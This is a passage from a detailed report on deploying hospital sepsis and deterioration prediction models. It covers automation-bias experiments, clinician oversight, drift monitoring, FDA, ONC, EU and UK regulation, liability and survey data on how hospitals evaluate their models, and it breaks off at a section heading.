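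For a typical sepsis model, missing septic patients who weren't flagged is probably a bigger danger than blindly trusting alerts. When 85% of alerts are false, staff have little reason to trust one blindly, and alert fatigue makes them more likely to ignore it. The absence of an alert, however, is nearly always right. In the worked example with 3% incidence, 885 of 1,000 patients triggered no alert, and only 12 of them (1.4%) had sepsis. Nurses will correctly learn from experience that unflagged patients are almost never septic, but those 12 patients were 40% of all sepsis cases.

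A hospital can check whether its staff have begun to wait for alerts. Stored scores from the silent trial show which patients with sepsis the model would have missed before launch. Analysts can compare how long those patients waited for treatment with how long missed patients have waited since the alerts went live. If the wait has grown and nothing else explains it, staff may be taking the lack of an alert as a sign that a patient doesn't have sepsis.

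The FDA's January 2026 guidance supports its concern about automation bias with a single article, published by an aerospace institute in 2004, as the law firm Cooley points out in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*. More recent experiments have tested clinicians directly.

### Experiments with wrong predictions

The best-known study of this question is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read written cases (vignettes) of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. After two cases without help, they saw six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased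 one. About half also saw an explanation, which showed the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

| Predictions shown | Diagnostic accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard, with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased, with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

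When shown without explanations, the biased predictions did almost four times as much harm as the standard predictions did good. At those rates, clinicians would be better off without the model if more than about one patient in five received a biased prediction. According to The Hospitalist, the loss was mostly in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment by the same group, in which 259 clinicians in nine states chose treatments for patients with the same three conditions. The main analysis covers only the decisions for which the model's prediction was wrong or, in a few cases, treated as wrong. Clinicians who saw the model's predictions got 50% of these decisions right, compared with 62% for those working alone.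 They gave more unneeded treatments and withheld more needed ones, so both wrong "likely" and wrong "unlikely" predictions seem to have misled them. They had read each case before the predictions appeared, but this evidently did not protect them.

In their own experiments in safety-critical work, Morey, Rayo and Woods also found that bad predictions made experts perform worse (*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, 2025). They cite a 2025 study by the AI research nonprofit METR, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. If clinicians misjudge their own performance in the same way, a staff survey will not show whether a model helps. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), by the same three researchers, proposes measuring, before deployment,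 how a tool changes people's performance. A hospital would do this by giving nurses some simulated patients with wrong scores and counting how many errors they catch.

Vignettes are an imperfect guide to how clinicians respond to live risk scores. The clinicians in Jabbour's studies could not examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait an hour to see what happened, which are all usual ways of catching an error, but they also worked without interruption. They were responding to a suggested diagnosis for a patient already known to be ill, whereas a nurse on a ward gets a warning that is usually false.

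Relying on a model for years might also erode the skill that staff need to check it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* recommends that researchers measure over-reliance and this loss of skill (*deskilling*) alongside accuracy. Deskilling would matter most when a hospital pauses the alerts, since wards would then depend on nurses who had stopped practising the skill. Hospitals could detect it by having staff assess a few simulated patients without scores before launch and again each year.

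### Is vigilance a safeguard?

*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues that hospitals cannot rely on clinicians' vigilance to make AI safe, because people are prone to error. The paper supports keeping clinicians involved and suggests design strategies that would make their vigilance more effective.

Other critics stress the burden that checking a model puts on clinicians. Toro-Tobon describes a specialist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that an AI tool has flagged as probable cancer. Accepting the output could lead to needless treatment. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and taking the blame if the tool was right. The clinician therefore has an incentive to go along with the tool even when they doubt it. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins, in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*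 (2025), calls the resulting burden on physicians "almost superhuman". The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports legal scholar Nicholson Price's related argument that rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially where money is short. Hospitals with little money are presumably also the least able to pay analysts to monitor the model.

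The case for relying on clinicians is that they have information the model lacks, including signs the record has no field for. The studies of nurses' worry and of CONCERN, described earlier, suggest this information is valuable.

The TREWS figures give a rough idea of how well clinicians judge live alerts. Clinicians evaluated about 28,000 flagged patients and confirmed sepsis in 10,644, about half of them correctly. They confirmed 71% of the true alerts, which implies that they rejected roughly three-quarters of the false ones. A flagged patient's chance of having sepsis was about one in four before review, one in two after a clinician confirmed the alert, and one in eight after a clinician rejected it. These figures somewhat overstate clinicians' accuracy if confirming an alert led to tests and treatment that helped the patient meet the definition of sepsis.

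The critics are too pessimistic about single alerts, at least when staff can go and look at the patient. Clinicians filter out most false alarms, which makes a model with a low PPV usable. But they are unreliable as the final safeguard, because patients whose alerts they reject are still at substantial risk. The critics are right that clinicians can't tell when a whole model is getting worse, since even a perfectly attentive nurse sees too few alerts to notice. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), a review, concludes that a nominal human in the loop is not enough when clinicians can't reliably detect errors, lack time to question outputs or receive too many of them.

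### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Explanations have been studied the most, and the results are discouraging. In the 2023 trial, adding an explanation to a biased prediction recovered only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The researchers had made the faults easy to see. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the highlighted areas of the X-ray were unrelated to the patient's condition, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) cites experimental evidence that explanations can even make wrong predictions harder to recognise, and warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. In a review of guidance on decision support, Evans (2026) calls the evidence on whether explanations improve usefulness and trust inconclusive.

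Explanations may be more useful for system-level oversight than at the bedside. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of recorded variables. Examining the model showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. If the hospital changed the timing of priests' visits, the predictions could become less accurate. A nurse reading the explanation for one patient might find the priest's visit a reasonable predictor, because the patient really is dying, but an analyst who lists the strongest predictors across all patients can see that the model relies on visits that have no effect on survival.

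The trial also tested only one kind of explanation, a highlighted image. A sepsis alert that lists a high lactate result and the time of the blood test gives the nurse facts to check. One nurse in *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing* asked for this kind of detail, specifically the reason for the alert and the patient's earlier trend. The X-ray results don't show whether such a list helps staff reject wrong scores, so a new trial would need to test this.

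**Hiding doubtful scores** reduces some errors but leaves more patients undertreated. In the 2025 experiment, half of the clinicians used a version that hid every wrong prediction and displayed the message "the model defers to you". This recovered part of the lost accuracy. But these clinicians, especially those who had never used AI in their practice, left significantly more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians did without AI. Perhaps they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in respiratory failure.

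Their test was also easier than real use. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so the software could hide all the wrong predictions while hiding few correct ones. A live system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, as COMPOSER does when it marks a patient as "indeterminate". This label is still better than a meaningless number, but the screen should show that the risk is unknown and the patient needs assessing. The hospital should also track these patients' outcomes separately.

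**Displays of missing inputs** could help because a nurse can read "no blood count yet" in a second and know what to do next. Neither Jabbour experiment included these displays, but they cost little to add, so a hospital need not wait for a trial before using them. It should still check whether staff act on them.

**Displays of uncertainty** are harder to design for a risk score, because a risk of 15% already expresses uncertainty about the patient. Staff can't tell whether the 15% is reliable or could as easily be 5% or 40%. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a system that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction made by AI tools that look for brain bleeds on scans, and sends a signal to the clinician. A radiologist can respond by studying the scan again. A ward nurse would need an equally clear next step, or they will ignore the signal.

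**Training** is widely recommended, but there is little evidence that it works. Price recommends onboarding, continuing support and narrow, clearly defined duties for clinicians. In the 2025 experiment, clinicians in the group with hidden predictions had to tick a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before they could continue. They still undertreated patients, which suggests that a single instruction isn't enough. Clinicians who had used AI before did better, which may mean that practice helps, but the researchers did not assign experience at random. Practice cases with wrong scores seem more promising than a slide on automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) offers a template for such cases. It tested physicians on difficult simulated patients and looked for submitted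 diagnoses that matched a wrong AI suggestion.

### Auditing disagreement

Hospitals can learn about a model by auditing the cases in which clinicians disagreed with it. Reviewers collect the alerts that clinicians rejected and the patients they worried about despite low scores, then read a sample of the charts to find out whether the clinician or the model was right. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) describes a National Health Service trust in Britain that studied the cases in which clinicians and a fracture detection system disagreed, then used the lessons to write a checklist for later AI projects. Other projects in the trust have since used it, but its developers do not count that as independent validation.

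*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also recommends tracking how often clinicians override a model. But the override rate is a weak signal because clinicians' judgements are often wrong. At the TREWS rates, clinicians confirm 71% of true alerts and about 26% of false ones. If PPV fell from 20% to 15%, the share of alerts they confirmed would fall only from 35% to about 33%. Detecting the fall in PPV this way would take about 5,500 alerts from each period, compared with 700 if the hospital has outcome labels. A change in staff habits could also easily hide the fall or be mistaken for one. Auditing overrides is more useful for finding out why the model fails. For instance, an audit might show that clinicians are usually right to reject alerts for patients on chemotherapy.

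Few published projects seem to describe a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing a model after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all of the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported such a mechanism. This finding calls for caution because Yesil does not name the review or explain what counted as a formal mechanism, and because a study can leave out a committee that the hospital does have. At least one committee, CHARTwatch's in Toronto, kept meeting after launch.

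## What does the law require before and after launch?

Nurses and doctors can't tell from the bedside that a model is getting worse, so it matters whether the law requires anyone else to check. That depends largely on whether the model counts as a medical device. The maker of a medical device generally needs a regulator's permission to sell it and has duties that continue after the sale. Models that aren't medical devices are mainly subject to general laws, such as those on discrimination and negligence.

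### When a model counts as a device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease as a medical device, unless it meets four criteria that Congress set in a 2016 law. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows which products FDA intends to pursue.

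To be exempt, software must pass all four tests:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or monitor, or a *pattern*, which FDA defines as repeated measurements of such a signal.
2. It works with medical information of the kind clinicians discuss when they decide on a patient's care, such as a potassium result.
3. It gives a clinician recommendations or options, not a specific diagnosis or instruction.
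4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The first two tests partly depend on how often staff or machines take a measurement. A single blood glucose result is medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. It treats hourly pulse and blood oxygen readings as a pattern, even if the software takes them from the EHR, but says that routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally aren't one. If nurses take vital signs every four hours, a model that uses them falls somewhere in between.

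For the fourth test, FDA recommends a plain description of how the developer built and validated the model, and a display that shows the clinician any missing or unexpected inputs. Software meant for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alert, fails the test even if it follows both recommendations. FDA considers that clinicians facing an urgent decision are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that urgency makes automation bias worse.

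FDA's examples separate urgent predictions from those that support planning:

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Alert for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis | Device |
| Alert for deterioration, based on hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Device |
| Risk of a future cardiovascular event, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Enforcement discretion |
| The same risk over the next 24 hours | Device |
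| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Enforcement discretion |
| Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Device |

*Enforcement discretion* means that FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. FDA applies this policy to software that would fail the third test because it gives only one recommendation, as long as only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests.

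Some hospital models fall between these examples. UCLA's model resembles the last row because it predicts death in hospital, but it uses information from before the operation and helps anaesthetists plan. A score for readmission within 30 days also looks closer to the transplant example than to a sepsis alert. A hospital that relies on such a comparison should record its reasons, because changing how staff use a model can change whether it counts as a device. If UCLA began updating its score during surgery and paging a team when it rose, the model would look much more like a device.

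### Models in use without clearance

Most of the sepsis and deterioration models that hospitals run are devices under FDA's reading of the law. Many AI tools for sepsis have nonetheless operated without FDA review, as general decision support, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). On 12 May 2026, the company Bayesian Health (2026) announced the first FDA clearance of a continuous AI sepsis monitor. If it was the first, FDA had not cleared the continuous monitors that hospitals were already using, including the second Epic Sepsis Model at hundreds of hospitals, COMPOSER in San Diego and Sepsis Watch at Duke.

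Developers can argue that their models fall outside the device rules. The statute's four tests include whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, but they don't mention urgency. The urgency condition is FDA's interpretation, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, US courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins rejected most false sepsis alerts, which also gives developers some support, but they rejected many true ones too. FDA has good reason to doubt that a busy clinician can review a model with more than a hundred inputs before deciding on antibiotics.

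The guidance classifies software by its purpose and makes no exception for models that hospitals build themselves. A separate FDA regulation exempts licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for their own practice. It is much less clear whether this exemption covers a health system that runs its own model on every inpatient, and a hospital that supplies its model to others would have a weaker claim to it.

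A model without FDA clearance may still be accurate, but FDA has not checked the developer's evidence, so the hospital's own silent trial matters more. Before buying a model, a hospital should ask the vendor in writing whether FDA has cleared it and, if so, which version and for which patients. If FDA has not cleared it, the vendor should explain which exemption it relies on.

### What FDA checked before it cleared a sepsis monitor

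Bayesian Health's founder, Suchi Saria, led the work on TREWS at Johns Hopkins. The company's device reads 115 items from the EHR and displays a "Sepsis Risk High" flag for adults anywhere from the emergency department to intensive care. FDA's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), shows that the agency received the application on 6 March 2025 and cleared the device on 30 April 2026, almost 14 months later.

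A 510(k) clearance means that FDA found a device substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The maker doesn't have to prove that patients live longer. The existing device in this case was Sepsis ImmunoScore, which makes a single prediction for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, whereas the new device monitors everyone continuously. FDA (2026) accepted that this difference raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness, and published a summary of the evidence with its clearance letter.

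The main study covered 7,732 hospital encounters at four hospitals, 233 of them with sepsis. Software first set aside encounters with no sign of infection or related organ damage, and physicians reviewed the others to decide who had sepsis and when it began. They also checked a sample of those the software had set aside.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis that the device flagged in time | 185 of 233 (79.4%) | 74.2–84.6% |
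| Encounters without sepsis that it did not flag | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) | 88.8–90.2% |
| Flags that were correct | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) | 10.0–13.2% |

Before the study, the company set a target for each of the first two measures: the lower end of the confidence interval had to exceed 80%. The device missed the target for the first measure. It would have needed to catch about 198 of the 233 cases, 13 more than it did. FDA still cleared the device based on its overall performance, including the accuracy of individual flags, taking into account that only about 3% of these patients had sepsis.

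Staff would have to assess between eight and nine flags to find a correct one. The PPV per encounter was 19%, because 784 patients without sepsis also received a flag. A hospital using a cleared model therefore still needs to plan for false alerts.

The sensitivity of 79% is not directly comparable with the 62% that researchers found for the second Epic model around Boston, because the tests differed. The Boston team used only scores from the eight hours before onset, while Bayesian's study counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours of onset, which could include flags after sepsis had begun. The device's inputs also include medicines, procedures and requests for a specialist's opinion, all of which can reflect a clinician's existing suspicion of sepsis.

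Company officials describe the device as the first cleared one to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. FDA's summary doesn't include the number of flags that came before clinicians began to act, so readers can't use it to check that claim. A hospital can check it during a silent trial by counting only flags that came before staff began to act.

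The clearance also covers only some patients. The company has not validated the device in children, in labour and maternity units, in patients who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, or in trauma patients who are not yet stable. A hospital that turns the flags on for every bed would be relying on untested predictions for some patients.

### Changes and monitoring after clearance

A clearance applies to the device as FDA reviewed it. If the maker later recalibrates or retrains the model, it must decide whether the change is significant enough to need a new application. In 2022, Congress allowed makers to cover foreseeable updates by submitting a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will make and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without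 submitting a new application.

For a sepsis model, the plan might allow the company to re-estimate the intercept once a year at each hospital, using at least 200 recent cases. The company would test the updated model on later patients and release it only if sensitivity stayed above a set level. The plan would not cover adding a new input or extending the model to children.

Bayesian's device has no authorised change control plan, according to its database entry. The company must therefore assess every change under the ordinary rules, and its clearance letter also requires it to review, approve and document design changes even if they don't need a new application. This protects hospitals against careless updates but could also delay a necessary one. A hospital may not be able to compensate by moving the alert threshold itself, as it can with Epic's model, because Bayesian's device shows staff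 a flag instead of a score.

Device makers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to FDA. Hospitals have a narrower duty to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. They have ten working days to report a death to both FDA and the maker, or a serious injury to the maker.

This system works better for sudden failures than for drift. If a software update stops the flags on every ward, the malfunction is obvious. But Bayesian's device missed about one in five cases in its own study, so one more missed case doesn't show that anything has changed.

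The company's *post-market performance management plan* is meant to detect a gradual decline in the device's performance. According to FDA's summary, the company will collect data on encounters and flags, investigate any decline, correct it if necessary and tell users how the device is performing. The summary does not give a schedule or specify how much decline would require the company to act. A hospital that buys the device should ask for the full plan and for results from its own site, since an average over all customers can hide a problem at one site.

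FDA has been considering whether to expect more. In September 2025, it asked for public comment by 1 December on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. Neither the request nor the guidance that followed in January 2026 added requirements, because the request only sought comment and the guidance covers which software is a device, not what device makers must do.

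### The vendor's model card

A second set of federal rules covers EHR software, which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies. Hospitals need certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's HTI-1 rule, which HHS (2023) called the first of its kind, required developers to give users information about the predictive tools in their products. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of American hospitals.

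From 1 January 2025, developers had to make 31 facts, called *source attributes*, available for each predictive tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a medical AI blog, lists the main ones: who built and paid for the tool, who it is for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. People often call this set of facts a *model card*. Developers also had to assess and manage each tool's risks.

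ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the duty applied to any predictive tool a developer supplied as part of its certified product, even if another company had built it. It would not have covered a model that a hospital built and ran separately.

The HTI-5 final rule, published in the *Federal Register* on 28 October 2026 as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), removes these duties. It deletes the paragraphs on source attributes, risk management and keeping both up to date, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* dates to 1 January 2027. Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December for the model card changes, which is consistent with ONC's plan in the *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*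 to revise the decision-support requirements on the rule's effective date. The old duties apply until 28 December.

ONC first proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. After public comment, it removed 14 and revised seven. It kept the model card change, although a large majority of the commenters on it were opposed.

Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, complying with the rule discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The first reason is probably correct, but the cards are most useful to other people. A list of training hospitals doesn't help a nurse who has a few minutes to assess a patient, but it does help the committee that decides whether to buy the model and the analyst who later compares its live accuracy with what the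 vendor promised.

FDA does not review all these models, which weakens ONC's point about FDA. For models that have run without FDA review, the HTI-1 duties were the main federal source of information about how the developer had tested them.

HTI-5 doesn't stop vendors from publishing model cards or hospitals from demanding them. A hospital should save copies of its vendors' current cards before 28 December, because it may need them as a baseline. Nonalgorithmic recommends that new contracts require the 31 attributes at purchase and again with every model update. Large health systems can probably insist on this, but small hospitals that buy standard products have less bargaining power, and they benefited most from a rule that applied to everyone.

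### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, as nearly every hospital does. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies this prohibition to *patient care decision support tools*, which range from paper flowcharts to machine learning models. The rule puts duties directly on the hospital, unlike the device and certification rules.

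Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The duty to identify these tools is ongoing, so a single check at launch isn't enough. Most models are covered because they use the patient's age. COMPOSER, for example, uses both age and sex.

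The rule doesn't forbid these inputs. Age is a risk factor for sepsis, and a model without it could be less accurate for everyone. The rule also doesn't set a maximum difference in accuracy between groups. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources, and on what it knew about the tool.

The general ban on discrimination still applies when a model leaves out race. In its silent trial, P-WIN, the Philadelphia intensive care model, caught a smaller share of emergencies in Black patients than in white patients. The difference could have been chance, but a hospital would be unwise to ignore a result like that. Measuring the gap again with more cases is an obvious reasonable effort.

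The duty on decision tools remains in force after a federal court struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025. Nonalgorithmic describes this duty as the only federal minimum for the many tools that FDA does not review. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) included the use of race, ethnicity, language, sex and date of birth among the facts developers had to disclose. HTI-5 will make the duty harder to meet, because hospitals will still need this information but vendors of certified software will no longer have to supply it.

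### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the four American tests. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis alert could plausibly be class IIb or III. For all three classes, the manufacturer must get a certificate from an independent *notified body* before selling the device, and must then collect data on its performance and report serious incidents.

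In the EU, hospitals can build and use their own devices without a certificate, on certain conditions. They may not transfer the device to another organisation, and they must show that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. They must also review experience from clinical use and correct any problems, so monitoring a hospital-built model for drift is a legal duty, although the regulation does not prescribe a method.

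The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. A hospital's own model needs no such assessment, so it may fall outside this category. For high-risk systems, the Act divides the duties between the *provider*, usually the vendor, and the *deployer*, here the hospital.

| Provider | Deployer |
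|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it |
| Monitor performance throughout the system's life, under a written plan | Monitor the system in use, following the provider's instructions |
| Investigate serious incidents and correct faults | Tell the provider about risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if the system may be unsafe |
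| Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |

The deployer's duties fit the evidence on drift better than a rule that a clinician must review each output, because they require the hospital as an organisation to monitor the model. However, the Act does not say how quickly a hospital must detect a decline, so a hospital that checks the model's results once a year might argue that it has complied.

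A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications, much as under an American change control plan. Before retraining a vendor's model on local data, a hospital should therefore check that the vendor's certified plan allows it.

The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 the EU's Council and Parliament agreed to postpone this to 2 August 2028. They chose an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for systems that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as software that triages emergency patients. The device regulation already applies, so the delay doesn't let vendors put off monitoring. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed changes to the device regulation, including to how it classifies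 software.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses device regulations from 2002, based on older European law. They put much stand-alone software in class I, where the maker declares compliance without an outside assessment. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, so the same sepsis model can need an independent certificate there but not in Great Britain.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) first strengthened the rules for devices already in use. Since 16 June 2025, makers have had to follow a post-market surveillance plan for each device, look for trends in incidents and, in most cases, report serious incidents within 15 days. The agency also plans to move more software into higher classes, which would require outside assessment before sale. In September 2025, it set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care.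 It also runs a test programme, the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators work through problems such as how to monitor a model that changes.

In England, a mandatory National Health Service standard, DCB0160, requires hospitals and other organisations that deploy health software to manage its clinical risks. A trained clinician, the *clinical safety officer*, oversees a hazard log and a written case that the system is safe to use, and the hospital must keep both up to date. For a sepsis model, the log might include a failed laboratory feed, a rise in false alerts and ward staff not knowing that alerts have stopped. The standard applies whatever the software's device class, so it also covers risks that a maker might miss in its own declaration.

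### Who is liable when something goes wrong?

Courts have decided few cases about live prediction models, so lawyers mostly reason from ordinary negligence law. A patient generally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused harm. The court would ask what a reasonable clinician would have done with the same patient and information, so neither following an alert nor ignoring one is negligent in itself.

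Suppose an alert with a PPV of 15% appears at 14:05. A nurse examines the patient, finds no sign of infection, records this and arranges another check in two hours. If the patient later develops sepsis, the nurse has a good defence, because most such alerts are false and the response was careful. A nurse who closed the alert at 14:06 without seeing the patient would have a much weaker defence, and the software's log would show both times. The patient would still have to prove that earlier treatment would probably have changed the outcome.

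Following an alert is no defence if the patient's condition contradicted the alert. FDA's clearance for Bayesian's device states that clinicians should not diagnose sepsis from the flag alone. A doctor who gave antibiotics to a patient with a known allergy solely because of the flag could not shift the blame to the software.

The hospital's own rules can also become evidence. If its policy requires an assessment within 30 minutes and staff usually take two hours, a patient's lawyer will cite the policy. A hospital should set a time limit that staff can meet and check that they meet it.

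It is harder for a hospital to defend running a model that it knows has drifted. Many American states hold hospitals directly responsible for some aspects of safety, as well as for their employees' mistakes. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a hospital must take reasonable care to maintain safe equipment and to adopt and enforce adequate policies. A lawyer could argue that a prediction model counts as equipment. If a control chart signalled a fall in sensitivity in March, and the hospital did nothing before a missed case in June, the chart would be evidence that the hospital knew about the problem.

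A hospital does not necessarily have to switch a model off at the first signal, because some signals are false alarms and a weakened model may still help more patients than it harms. The hospital needs to show that it investigated promptly, warned staff if necessary and had a reason for keeping the alerts on. A short note written at the time, with the latest figures and the name of the person who decided, is far better evidence than an explanation written after a lawsuit begins.

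Managers would be unwise to avoid monitoring so that the hospital can't be blamed for ignoring the results. A court can also consider what the hospital should have known, and ignorance is harder to excuse when methods for detecting drift have been published. Without records, the hospital would also struggle to defend a model that was working properly.

The vendor may share responsibility, but contracts often limit what a hospital can recover from it. FDA clearance doesn't generally protect a maker from lawsuits under state law, because the Supreme Court held in 1996 that a finding of substantial equivalence is not a full review of safety. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, which affects whether a patient has to prove the vendor was careless.

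The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured patients will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. A maker can usually escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it sold the product. It will lose that defence if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the software was still under its control. A vendor that knows its sepsis model has drifted, and could fix it, would therefore take a legal risk by not doing so.

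## Who in the hospital should be responsible for a live model, and what does it take?

The law leaves much of the checking after launch to hospitals, and they do it unevenly. Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 American hospitals in a 2025 *Health Affairs* study and found that 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals that did, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias, such as a higher rate of false alerts in one racial group (Fierce Healthcare, *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*).

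### Which hospitals check their models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports federal figures from the same survey and the next one. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models built into the EHR.

| Hospitals using predictive models that evaluated them for | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
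| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Performance after launch, all or most models | Not asked | 58% |
| Performance after launch, at least a few models | Not asked | 79% |

Nong's figures are close to the "all or most" rows for 2023, so the gap between 61% and 82% overstates the one-year improvement. The like-for-like rise in accuracy checks is 8 percentage points.

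Even these figures are probably too high, because hospitals reported on themselves, about half of those invited replied, and a hospital could answer yes after a single check after launch. Another 18% did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models after launch, although the person answering was typically the chief information officer.

Small and independent hospitals check their models less. The table compares independent hospitals with members of multi-hospital systems, and *critical access* hospitals, which are small and remote, with all others. The last three rows appear to count hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models.

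| 2024 | Independent | In a system | Critical access | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use predictive models | 37% | 86% | 50% | 80% |
| Evaluate accuracy | 41% | 76% | 59% | 74% |
| Evaluate bias | 31% | 62% | 47% | 60% |
| Evaluate after launch | 38% | 62% | 47% | 61% |

The gap in accuracy checks between independent and system hospitals grew from 22 points in 2023 to 35 points in 2024. Nong and colleagues also found that local evaluation was more common in hospitals that had higher profit margins and in those that built their own models. Building and evaluating a model require the same skills. A hospital that buys a model "off the shelf", in Nong's words, may therefore be the most likely to have patients who differ from those in the training data and the least able to detect the difference.

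*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports the newest federal figures, which come from a 2025 survey and cover use but not evaluation. It found that 69% of hospitals used predictive models. The difference from the earlier 71% doesn't show a fall in use, because this study also counted models outside the EHR and treated "don't know" as a no. Other things being equal, hospitals in a system were 24 points more likely to use predictive models than independent ones, and hospitals in the top fifth for operating margin were 13 points more likely than the rest.

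Hospitals using any AI reported an average of nine out of 16 kinds of use, including software that drafts clinical notes. A committee that once reviewed a few risk scores may now have to review all of these as well.

### Owners, a committee and a list

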